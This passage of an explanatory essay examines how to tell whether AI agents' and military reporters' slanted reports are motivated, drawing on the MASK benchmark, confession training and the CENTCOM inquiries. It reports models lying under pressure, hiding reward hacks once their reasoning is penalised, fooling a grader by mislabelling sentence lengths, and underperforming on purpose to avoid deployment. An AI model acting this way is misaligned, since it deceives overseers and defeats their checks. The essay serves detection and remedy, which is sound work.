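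The fidelity gap is a poor measure for this test because it has to shrink as a report approaches completeness. Suppose the agent keeps 60 percent of the favorable findings and 40 percent of the adverse ones when limited to four sentences, and 96 and 91 percent without a limit. The gap falls from 20 points to 5, which would suggest that compression caused most of the slant. But the odds that the agent keeps a favorable finding are 2.3 times the odds for an adverse one with the limit and 2.4 times without it, so the agent is about as selective as before. Højmark and colleagues also compare odds, because a difference in percentages can vanish near 0 or 100 percent even when the underlying preference is strong.

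### Asking what the agent knew

An agent can't deliberately hide a finding it never noticed, so one check is to ask it about the finding afterwards. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, does this systematically for false statements. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a factual proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about the proposition. Separate neutral prompts test whether the model has a stable belief about it, by repeating the factual question several times and adding related ones. Another model extracts the answers, and the statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

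Accuracy is scored separately by comparing the agent's belief with the truth, so an agent that misreads the log and reports what it believes is inaccurate but honest.

Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent of examples and Grok 2 in 63 percent. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that accuracy and honesty differ, and that a capable model's false report may not be a mistake.

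Scores on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, now range from about 42 to 96 percent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a stricter scoring method and found scores of about 45 percent for most of the models it compared and 88.3 percent for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

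The leaderboard score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief earn full credit. These make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. At a typical 30 percent, a model that scores 96 lied in 4 percent of examples and told the truth in 66 percent, so 94 percent of its clear answers were honest. That share is only 29 percent for a model that scores 50, which lied in 50 percent of examples and told the truth in 20 percent.

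An agent whose job is to report failures fails the reader if it says nothing clear about one. *The MASK Benchmark* by design does not measure such omissions. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper argued that evasion is neither obviously dishonest nor obviously honest, which is reasonable for someone answering a question about poverty rates but less so for an agent with that job.

MASK also doesn't separate an agent's own interest from its operator's. In about a quarter of the unpublished examples, the system prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user a different story. These examples most resemble a status report, because the model has the facts in front of it, as it would with a log. But a model that goes along with the prompt may be obeying the operator, as Mythos 5.1 sometimes does when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. A report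 slanted on an operator's orders is also motivated, but changing the agent's training reward may be the wrong fix.

A model can score well on honesty and still adapt to its grader. Before any extra training, gpt-oss-120b shifted its choice between two coding constructs by an average of 33 percentage points toward whichever it believed the grader preferred. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, the shift was 86 points. This doesn't contradict the model's high honesty score, because coding style is harmless, but the score would not have revealed how sensitive the model was to the grader's preferences.

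In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played a game in which an imposter must deceive the other players over many moves. The models' MASK scores did not significantly predict how often they won as the imposter. With only 12 models, a correlation below about 0.58 would not have been significant, and winning measures skill at deception more than willingness to deceive.

To adapt the idea to omissions, an operator could save the session just before the agent writes its report, then let it write the report as usual in one branch and ask it a neutral question in the other, such as whether anything happened to the vaccine. If the agent can't answer correctly, it probably missed or misread the finding, and there is no reason to suspect a motive. If it answers that 400 doses spoiled, it probably knew about the loss when it wrote the report. Compression is still a likely explanation, though, because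 an honest summarizer also knows what it left out.

A better question to ask the agent is which three findings the supervisor most needs to know. If the agent names the vaccine among them, but its four-sentence report omits the vaccine and includes a clean tire inspection, lack of space is no longer a convincing explanation either. This test compares what the agent reports with what it considers important, much as MASK compares statements with beliefs.

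Asking for a ranking without naming any finding also makes it less likely that the question itself alerts the agent to the omission. Asking the agent outright whether it lied is less reliable. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this in a follow-up that removed the pressure to lie. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases in which it had been clearly honest or dishonest. That supports the benchmark, but if such answers were used to judge individual reports, about one judgment in six would be in dispute.

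### Reasons the agent doesn't write down

An agent's written reasoning can show that a slant is motivated if it states the motive, as with the broken promise. Reasoning that states no motive is much weaker evidence that there was none. In tests for reward-seeking on the two o3 versions, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. At least 7 percent of transcripts therefore contained an action aimed at the grader without any reasoning about graders.

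Training can widen this difference. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) rose by 26 percent in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure likely caused the drop in mentions.

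If those signs track the actual number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones increased from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was improving. Penalizing an agent for writing "I'll leave out the crane" could likewise stop it from writing the sentence but not from leaving out the crane, although this run involved shortcuts in tasks, not reports.

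Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Højmark and colleagues summarize two results from Anthropic. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Awareness alone is weak evidence of a motive, because a model can be aware of a grader and still report honestly. The result for Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence. When researchers pushed its activations away from the pattern associated with graders, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, so the pattern helped produce the behavior.

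Similar interventions can make models more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of shifting Llama 3.3 70B's activations toward honesty. These methods raised the model's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent, with smaller gains when the model was pressured to make up statistics. Missing knowledge therefore does not fully explain the model's false answers.

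An experimenter could suppress the grader pattern while a reporting agent writes and see whether the crane reappears in the report. The experimenter would also have to count favorable and neutral findings, because if all kinds of findings become more common, the intervention has probably just made the agent write more.

### Combining weak tests

Several of these tests together can be decisive, even though no single one is. Suppose the operator initially puts the chance that the logistics agent's slant depends on its reward at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Four tests then come out as expected if the slant is motivated. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. An operator could estimate real ones by running the tests on models trained with and without a motivated slant.

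| Result | Chance if motivated | Chance if not | Ratio | Probability of a motive after this result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks without the stake | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| The agent omits its own failures more than another agent's | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| The agent is equally selective without a length limit | 70% | 35% | 2 | 33% |
| The agent ranks the omitted finding among the most important | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% |

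No single result makes a motive more likely than not. If the results are independent, their ratios multiply:

1/4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 82 percent. If the stake test had failed, its ratio would have been 40/80, or 0.5, and the probability would have been 43 percent with the other three results unchanged.

Multiplying the tests' factors is valid only if the tests don't share a flaw. For example, an agent that recognizes tests may change its behavior in all four. If the author test adds no evidence beyond the stake test, the operator should leave out the author test's factor of 2, which lowers the probability from 82 to 69 percent.

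Suppose the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a motive, and that slanted reports resemble the hacks in Google's run. An unmotivated agent never mentions a motive, while a motivated one leaves it out 11.2 percent of the time before its reasoning is trained and 36.4 percent afterwards. Finding no mention would lower the probability that the slant is motivated from 82 percent to 34 percent in the first case, but only to 62 percent in the second. An operator who doesn't know whether the developer trained the reasoning can't tell which figure applies.

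## Can an inquiry establish that military reporting was slanted?

An operator can rerun an agent under changed conditions, but anyone investigating human reporters has only the reports they wrote. Two US inquiries examined the same command's intelligence reports this way. One found them consistently too optimistic, and the other found no systematic distortion.

The reports came from the intelligence staff of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, and concerned the war against the Islamic State. In May 2015, two complainants accused the staff's leaders of altering analysts' work to make Iraqi forces look stronger and the Islamic State weaker than the evidence warranted, but the leaders denied it.

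Some of the disputed changes also had an innocent explanation. In October 2014 the leaders cut the daily intelligence summary from more than ten pages to two or three. One complainant saw this as a way to control the content, while other analysts thought the commander needed something shorter. In February 2015, Islamic State fighters attacked Al Asad air base and broke through the perimeter before they died. The final summary left out most of the details and called the attack unsuccessful. Lack of space can explain the missing details but not the word "unsuccessful", since "attackers breached the perimeter" takes only four words.

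### Final reports compared with events

The House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016), made up of three Republican congressmen, compared CENTCOM's finished reports with those of other intelligence agencies and with what happened in four campaigns in Iraq. It found that CENTCOM's reports were consistently more positive than the other agencies' and typically more optimistic than events warranted.

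Judging assessments against later events is a harsh test, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong. The other agencies' assessments are a better baseline, since those agencies weren't running the campaign. But they did not always have the same evidence as Central Command, which also heard from officers in the field. Its leaders used those accounts to revise what analysts had written. Nobody the task force interviewed could give an example of a field report making an assessment more pessimistic. Either the field reports were one-sided or the leaders used them selectively.

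The House task force also compared reports meant for different readers, much like the test of changing the reader. It found that weekly and monthly reports for the command's senior leaders were generally more positive than similar reports that the commander was unlikely to see. This suggests that the intended reader affected how positive the reports were, although the two sets may also have differed in their authors and subjects.

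The task force interviewed only ten people and spoke to one complainant by phone, while four other analysts declined to take part. Defense Department officials sat in on the interviews, and the department supplied only some of the reports the task force requested.

On intent, the task force recorded only that many analysts perceived a deliberate effort to bias their work. Mike Pompeo, one of its members, went further in a statement quoted by Courthouse News, saying that the leaders had "manipulated the command's intelligence products". The Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) noted that the findings did not suggest any such effort by the White House.

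### First drafts compared with final versions

The second inquiry had far more resources. For the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and searched 17 million files. They also drew a random sample of 140 from the 1,301 intelligence products of four types that the command issued between May 2014 and September 2015. For 137 of these they found both the first draft and the final version, and counted 60 edits that changed the tone:

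| Effect of the edit | Number |
|---|---|
| Islamic State looks weaker | 30 |
| Islamic State looks stronger | 15 |
| Iraqi forces look stronger | 7 |
| Iraqi forces look weaker | 8 |

Edits that made the Islamic State look weaker were twice as common as edits that made it look stronger, but the difference did not reach the investigators' threshold of 90 percent confidence. If each of these 45 edits were an independent coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 times in 100. But edits to the same report are not independent, and all 60 edits in the sample came from 32 reports. The sample was too small to establish a slant in the edits or to rule one out.

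The investigators also rated the overall tone of each report, and this result pointed the other way. Of the 14 reports whose tone about the Islamic State changed, nine made it look stronger after the change. The Inspector General called this difference statistically significant, but 14 coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. The result is weak unless the weighting of the different report types mattered a lot. The scale also had only three levels (positive, neutral and negative), so an edit that turned a disaster into a setback would not have changed the rating.

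A more serious problem is that the comparison started from the first draft, so it could not detect bad news that analysts never wrote down. The investigators concluded that some analysts censored their own work because they believed their leaders had a preferred story.

Investigators also learned little about motive from the records. They could determine who had changed the tone, or at what level, in only 9 of the 32 reports, and why in only one. They found no emails in which leaders knowingly put out false intelligence, and no one gave them a specific example of it.

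At a February 2017 hearing (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Inspector General Report*, 2017), oversight subcommittee chair Vicky Hartzler asked which side had borne the burden of proof. Acting Inspector General Glenn Fine replied that his office had not applied a burden of proof and had looked at what the evidence showed. That makes the office's conclusion harder to interpret, because "we did not find intentional distortion" could mean that distortion was unlikely or only that nobody could prove it.

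### Why the conclusions differed

| | House task force | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Final reports with other agencies' reports and with events | First drafts with final versions, plus testimony and emails |
| Standard of proof | None stated | 90 percent confidence for the sample; no burden of proof overall |
| Optimism | Consistently more positive than other agencies | No systematic distortion, though some outside officials found the reports more positive than their own |
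| Intent | Reported as the analysts' perception | Not found |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the final reports are compared with. If analysts leave bad news out of their drafts, the final versions can match the drafts and still be more positive than anyone else's reports. Some of the Inspector General's own witnesses supported the task force on this point. The Joint Staff's director of intelligence, about as disinterested a witness as either inquiry had, had read the same sources and found Central Command's view more positive than his own. He added that such differences were not unusual.

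A sincere editor could also have produced the optimism. According to the Inspector General, the command's intelligence director was cautious and hesitated to publish findings that officers in the field had not confirmed. Suppose those officers confirm 80 percent of the good news about the Iraqi units they are training and 50 percent of the bad. An editor who publishes only confirmed findings would then create a fidelity gap of 30 points, even though the same rule applies to every finding. However, some analysts said that leaders demanded more proof for bad news than for good, which would not be even-handed, while other witnesses denied that leaders did this.

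Pressure can slant reports even if nobody plans it. One division leader told investigators that after getting "lit up by a three-star" often enough, people start looking for less inflammatory ways to present the same facts. That would be motivated distortion as defined here, because people are responding to an incentive. A search for leaders who knowingly falsified intelligence would not detect this kind of softening.

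Neither inquiry could change the incentive and see whether the reports changed. The closest thing to such a test was the arrival of a new commander and intelligence director in 2016. In an annual survey covering attempts to distort or suppress analysis, unfavorable responses from the command fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2016, while the average for the combatant commands rose from 23 to 25 percent. The drop fits the view that the old leadership was the problem, but by then the command had also been under investigation for a year and had introduced regular meetings with analysts. And the survey measured only what analysts believed. Comparing drafts with final versions from before and after the change in leadership would have been a better test.

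### False reports that deceive nobody

Reports can be false even when nobody is shortening them or trying to mislead a commander. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how this happens in the US Army. It cites a 2002 study that found company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a company that did nothing else could complete only 86 percent of the training. If companies can't admit this, they will all falsely report 100 percent.

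Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers. Most at first denied ever submitting a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually gave examples. One captain recalled that a squad of nine would choose its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone tried to move them.

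Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed these figures, and some had sent in false ones themselves in earlier jobs. The reports are overclaims, and they serve the interest of the reporting officer, who would get into trouble for an honest answer. But an inquiry that looked for a deceived reader or an order to lie would find neither. Officers send in false figures because they face a requirement that nobody can meet and a form that leaves no room to say so. The agents that faced impossible tasks and fixed answer formats were in a similar position.

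Burdensome paperwork also led to omissions. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers had to make a slide presentation for every contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said some stopped reporting contacts to avoid it. This matches the theoretical result that a fixed burden on disclosure is enough to make people withhold information. A headquarters counting the reports might have concluded that an area was getting safer.

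One of the examples looks much more like slanting in the reporter's own interest. A colonel explained that ratings of partner forces dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose again as it prepared to leave. Real progress could explain the rise during each deployment, but it is hard to see why partner forces would get worse at every handover. A commander looks more successful if the ratings are low on arrival and high on departure. An inquiry that had the dated ratings could check for this pattern without asking anyone about motives.

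Wong and Gerras did not check these officers' recollections against records, so their study can't show how common each practice is. It does give good reason to ask whether officers could have reported truthfully before asking who wanted a false report.

### Language models in military reporting

US officials now use language models to draft some official reports, through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and about half a million heavy users in September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). These figures don't show how many reports the models write, because a user may instead ask for a summary, a translation or a piece of code.

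The Pentagon is also bringing the tools into military units. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a task force is streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. The Defense Logistics Agency's bots are another example. All of these cases are American, so they don't show what other armed forces do.

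The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Such testing can help show whether a tool protects the information people enter, but not whether its summaries keep bad news as reliably as good news. It is unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon compares the summaries with their sources, and no fidelity gap has been published for these tools.

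### Running the same report again

An inquiry into an AI agent's report could give the same agent the same record again and change one condition. At Central Command, the analysts would have had to write their October 2014 reports again under another director, with no memory of the originals.

Suppose the logistics agent left the broken crane out of a report, and a ship then arrived that nobody could unload. Investigators restore the agent's session to the point just before it wrote the report and run it 100 times, because a model's output varies from run to run. The crane is missing from 80 of the reports. When they run it another 100 times without the grading that rewarded reports nobody questioned, the crane is missing from 30.

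We can apply these numbers to the original report as well as to the agent's general tendency. At most 30 of the 80 omissions would have happened without the grading, so the grading was necessary for at least 50 of them, or 62.5 percent. It was necessary for at most 70, or 87.5 percent, because only 70 of the ungraded runs included the crane. The chance that the grading caused the omission in the original report is therefore between 62.5 and 87.5 percent, which would meet a standard of "more likely than not" but not one of near certainty. With only 100 runs per condition, the lower figure could be anywhere from about 49 to 73 percent because of sampling error, so a careful inquiry would use more runs.

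Investigators could do the same with a longer length limit or a disinterested reporter. They could also replay each layer of a reporting chain separately. If the coordinating agent receives a report that mentions the crane but leaves the crane out of its own report in most runs, the coordinating agent is at fault, not the logistics agent. The Inspector General had to reconstruct this kind of history from emails and badly named files.

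Like the stake test, replays can miss a slant that training has turned into a habit, and the agent may recognize that it is being investigated.

### What could prevent a replay

A replay requires everything the agent had when it wrote the report, including its instructions, the tool outputs and the messages from other agents. If an officer drafted the report with a chatbot, investigators also need the officer's request. Without it, they could blame the model for a slant when the officer had asked for a more positive tone.

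Even a complete log covers only what the agent looked up. Without the grading, the agent might have checked the port's maintenance records, which it never opened the first time, and their contents on that day may be gone. Investigators can avoid this problem by replaying only the final writing step, but then they will miss any slant in what the agent chose to investigate, just as they would if they started from an analyst's first draft.

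The model may also have changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal on August 31, 2026. If an inquiry begins a year after an incident, the vendor may have withdrawn the version that wrote the report. Investigators could use its successor, but they would first have to show that it behaves the same way. They would need a batch of old reports and their source records to do this, since one report isn't enough.

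Secrecy limits who can check the result. The Inspector General's full report was more than 500 classified pages long, and the public version left out most of the testimony and many details of the disputed examples. Investigators would have to replay classified records on a network cleared for them, where their preferred comparison model might not be available. The investigators could publish results from an invented record with a similar structure, but a model might handle that record differently from the real one.

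Speed is a problem for any inquiry after the fact. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to support decisions far faster than anyone could review a log. The Inspector General reported 20 months after the complaints. Replaying an agent's report a few hundred times might take only hours, but a commander with seconds to choose a target will have acted by then.

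## Which remedy fits which cause?

Suppose a supervisor responds to a month of favorable reports by raising the logistics agent's limit from four sentences to seven. If the agent picks findings regardless of whether they are good or bad, it will now report about two of the three adverse ones instead of about one. If it picks the findings least likely to prompt a question, it will fill the longer report with the seven favorable findings in the log and still not mention the vaccine.

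The opposite mistake is to treat an honest agent as a dishonest one. Suppose the supervisor penalizes the agent for every problem it omits but keeps the limit of 30 words. The three adverse findings take up 41 words in the log, so the agent can mention all three only by cutting details, such as the 9 days until the filters run out. The supervisor can then no longer tell which problem is most urgent.

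### More room, or a better question

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three ways cooperating agents lose information. The message format may be unable to carry the information needed for the decision, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the recipient may misuse the facts it gets.

Honest agents can still give useless reports if the format leaves out what they know. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one arrived, and each reports only the probability that the two match. Both correctly say 50 percent whatever they have seen, so their reports don't help, but naming the connectors would settle the question. In a harder version with three specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. A supervisor who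 asks each agent for a risk score could have the same problem.

To study selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a repair manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another agent an error code. A third model had to find the right entry from their messages, which could total 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The results were the same for two sizes of the open model Qwen, except that only the larger one took the compact-code test:

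| How the agents communicated | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The manual's entries go out before anyone asks | 74 of 100 |
| The agent with the error code asks first | 100 of 100 |
| The sender knows the code from the start | 100 of 100 |
| No one asks, but the limit is 1,024 tokens | 100 of 100 |
| No one asks, but the entries are in a compact code | 50 of 50 |

The first method worked less well than its score of 74 suggests. The right entry reached the reader in only 29 cases, so most of the correct answers were guesses.

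Each of the other rows is a repair for compression loss. The third is the closest to an instruction that names the decision, such as "I have to decide today whether to send North Base an emergency shipment". It also used the fewest tokens, with the sender needing only 10. Asking first took 28 tokens of messages but about three times as much computation as sending entries unasked, because it required three model calls instead of one.

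Giving agents more space for their reports won't always help, because they may not use the space they already have. When a language model chose which entries to send, it sent an average of 2.8 or 4.9, depending on the model's size, although seven would have fit. The prompt had advised it to send no more than five. These agents had nothing to hide, which is another reason not to treat a short report as a sign of concealment.

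More space can also move the problem to the reader. With a manual of 1,024 entries in compact code and a limit of 256 tokens, the reader received everything but still got 3 of 25 cases wrong. When Chu and Shen let it reason for longer, it got all 25 right. Asking first can fail too. Google's small Gemma model left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and got slightly fewer correct with this method (35) than without it (37).

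In these tests, the agent with the error code knew exactly what to ask. A supervisor who doesn't know that the port has only one crane won't ask about it, so specific questions need to be combined with an open one. A fixed field for adverse findings, such as "Problems that could stop deliveries in the next two weeks", serves as the open question. There seems to be no comparable experiment on such fields, but the argument for them is fairly strong. They reserve space for bad news, and an agent that wants to leave out the crane has to write "none", which a checker can compare with the log. The field needs room for several problems, or it will cause compression loss too.

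### Correcting a habit

If an agent omits bad news out of habit and has nothing to gain by it, the supervisor can try telling it what to do differently. For example, an agent that keeps only the top of a log needs an instruction to read to the end, or logging software that lists exceptions first.

The best evidence that precise instructions help comes from a test of agents' actions rather than their reports. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude models had to replace a leaked password without opening files that held other services' secrets. They opened such a file in 11 of 24 runs, each time because they searched the whole code repository for the leaked password. Ghosh then repeated the rule at that step of the instructions and added that filtering the search results did not make the search acceptable. The count fell to 0 of 24. By contrast, a general instruction not to guess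 and to report anomalies only halved undisclosed failures in the impossible tasks described earlier. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but an instruction like "list everything broken, late or spoiled before you choose your four sentences" would plausibly work better than "be honest about problems".

Alternatively, the reader can leave the agent unchanged and correct for the findings it omits. Suppose reporters without a stake have been measured to keep 80 percent of favorable findings and 74 percent of adverse ones, and a month of reports contains 160 favorable findings and 37 adverse ones. Dividing by the retention rates gives an estimate of about 200 favorable and 50 adverse findings in the logs, so the reports omit about 13 adverse findings.

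With the correction, the supervisor can estimate how many problems are missing but can't learn that one of them is the crane. The estimate also depends on the agent behaving like the baseline reporter. If the agent has a stake and keeps only 60 percent of adverse findings, the logs contain about 62 problems, and the supervisor's estimate of 50 is too low. The correction is therefore most useful for deciding how many logs to open.

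### Changing what pays

Removing a motive usually means changing what the grader rewards. A grader who sees only the final report can end up penalizing disclosure, so the grader needs to see the agent's log as well. Smyth and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, which is that training never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it if the tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Some of the training tasks therefore have to be hard enough for the agent to fail.

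Developers can't see what a model believes, so they can't directly reward it for reporting its beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that in many cases rewarding truth is enough. In its example, an infallible video review checks every decision a football referee made after the match is over. If the referee earns a reward for each correct call, his best policy is to call what he believes he saw, even though he will sometimes be wrong. But a reward for true statements doesn't discourage omissions, since "All drivers hold current licenses" is true despite what it leaves out. To catch omissions, the grader also has to score the report against a list of the findings in the log.

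Ghosh's environments show how a developer could build such a reward. In one task, the agent writes a small piece of software and reports whether its tests passed. One of the 17 tests fails for every correct solution, so the honest report is "failed". Outside the agent's reach, a separate program signs a record of every command, and the agent earns the reward only if its report matches that record. Before releasing a task, Ghosh checks that honest solutions score 1 and that scripted cheats, such as faked test runs, score 0. The published results come from existing Claude models, so they don't show what training on these rewards would do. (Ghosh's company also sells licenses for further tasks of this kind.)

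The grader must not rely on the agent's own claims of success. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator of computer environments that learned to add assurances of success to its simulated tool outputs. Its scores from the judge rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

Random checks take less work than scoring every report. In the earlier example, leaving out the crane gained the agent 0.3 approvals on average. If a caught omission loses the agent three approvals, the operator has to catch more than one in ten omissions to make them unprofitable. The better method that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes found only 37 percent of omissions. With a checker like that, the operator must check more than 27 percent of reports. To avoid punishing compression, the penalty should apply only when the agent left out a serious finding and kept a trivial one.

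Penalties large enough to make reporting the best policy may still fail if the agents have already learned to stay silent. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) study agents that share a team reward for completed tasks, where any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting. Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1 point to the team, and random audits deduct an average of 0.375 points for each silent agent. If all four report, the team gives up 1 point but avoids 1.5 points in penalties. If only one reports, the team still gives up 1 point but avoids only 0.375, so an agent that starts reporting alone lowers the team's reward.

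If the four agents share one policy, as copies of a model do, and each stays silent with probability p, the team's expected reward is

p⁴ − 1.5p

Training follows the slope of this curve, leading to reporting if p starts below about 0.72 and to complete silence if p starts above that. Reporting becomes the better policy once the expected fines total more than 1 point, but they would have to total more than 4 points to get a team that starts out almost silent to report. Smaller fines are therefore enough if checks are introduced before silence becomes a habit.

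Casheekar and Tangirala confirmed the main prediction with small neural networks, which are much simpler than language models. At one audit budget, a single network shared by all agents learned to report reliably in none of 48 runs when the agents acted independently, and in all 48 when they all took the same action.

Another way to remove a motive is to have a fresh copy of the model write the report. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own failures too leniently, and a fresh copy has no failures of its own to excuse. However, a copy that went through the same training may also tend to write reports that nobody questions. It also has to read the log directly, because it can't recover what the worker's account left out.

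### Paying for confessions

A developer can also leave the main reward unchanged and add a separate one for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or judgment calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission.

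In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. It would mean the model failed to confess about 9 percent of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half of the cases, or 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

A stronger result comes from an experiment in which the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

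*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how training can reward a model for cheating on a task but also for admitting it afterwards. Suppose a model can solve a coding task 10 percent of the time and fool the grader 50 percent of the time. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. In its confession, the model might again fool the grader half the time by denying that it cheated, but it can instead point to the exact line where it cheated. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

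This argument is convincing for admissions, which are easy to check, but weaker for denials. "Nothing went wrong" is as hard to verify as the original work, so a model that can predict which false denials the grader will miss may still do better by lying. OpenAI's results suggest that current models rarely lie this way, since most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, but the results can't show whether more capable models will.

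Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The training made the model much more likely to state that it had broken a particular instruction when it had misbehaved, but changed little when it had not.

The exception was a test in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not state that this was to stay under the threshold. An operator could learn from such a confession that something went wrong but would still have to test for a motive.

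Training a model to admit one kind of fault may make it more likely to admit others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to confess factual errors and then questioned them about hidden objectives in sabotage tasks. In the version published in 2026, they report that this questioning detected the trained models' hidden objectives almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98) but detected none in the untrained model, which lied. The trained models revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details.

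For the logistics agent, the request for a confession could include the instruction "tell the supervisor about anything that could stop deliveries". The agent would be rewarded for admitting that it left out the crane, and would have room to do so outside the four sentences. A confession would therefore help with compression loss as well as motivated distortion. It wouldn't help if the agent never realized that the crane mattered. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly only the questions that someone thought to ask.

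### When auditing makes reports worse

Random checks worked in theory in the example above, but people sometimes respond to checks by hiding more. Keil and colleagues studied nine government software projects, all overseen by a state board that could cut off their funds. Project managers who found the board's questions unfair or useless told it as little as they could. The auditors took this as a sign of incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made the managers more guarded still. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust and saw the full cycle in five of the projects.

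On one project, an auditor asked a manager whether he had a schedule for which counties would come next. He had a plan that gave the order of the counties but no dates, and he answered no. The agency's head soon heard that the project had no schedule at all. Another manager complained that public questioning made agencies "start hiding things". On a different project, asking for longer reports would not have helped, because the monthly reports already contained figures showing that staff could not finish their training by the deadline. The supervisor knew this but did not mark it as a risk, and the auditors did not notice.

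The study doesn't establish that audits generally make reporting worse. Every project was under audit, so there were no unaudited projects to compare them with, and in some cases the misreporting may have come first. On one project, the auditors asked few questions, and the managers still reported unfinished work as complete. On another, the threat of an outside audit at the agency's expense led to changes in the reporting, and the auditors later relaxed.

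The one project without any misreporting is perhaps the most useful example. Its managers were angry that auditors insisted on attending their meetings, but the two sides had agreed early on what the reports should contain. On another project, the chief information officer got good results by phoning the board's most active questioner before each meeting to find out what he would ask. The equivalent for an AI agent is to let the reader ask questions before the agent writes its report.

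The same cycle can develop with AI agents even if they don't resent their auditors. If a supervisor asks more questions whenever an agent discloses a problem, and each question lowers the agent's reward, training will favor agents that disclose less. The operator can prevent this by not reducing the agent's reward for follow-up questions about a problem it disclosed.

Keil and colleagues suggest that both sides reveal their methods, but they haven't tested this. The state's auditors had refused to share their list of more than 100 checks because they feared managers would write their reports to suit it. An agent's operator can publish the rule that serious problems in the log must appear in the report, and keep secret only which reports it will check.

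### Giving one agent responsibility

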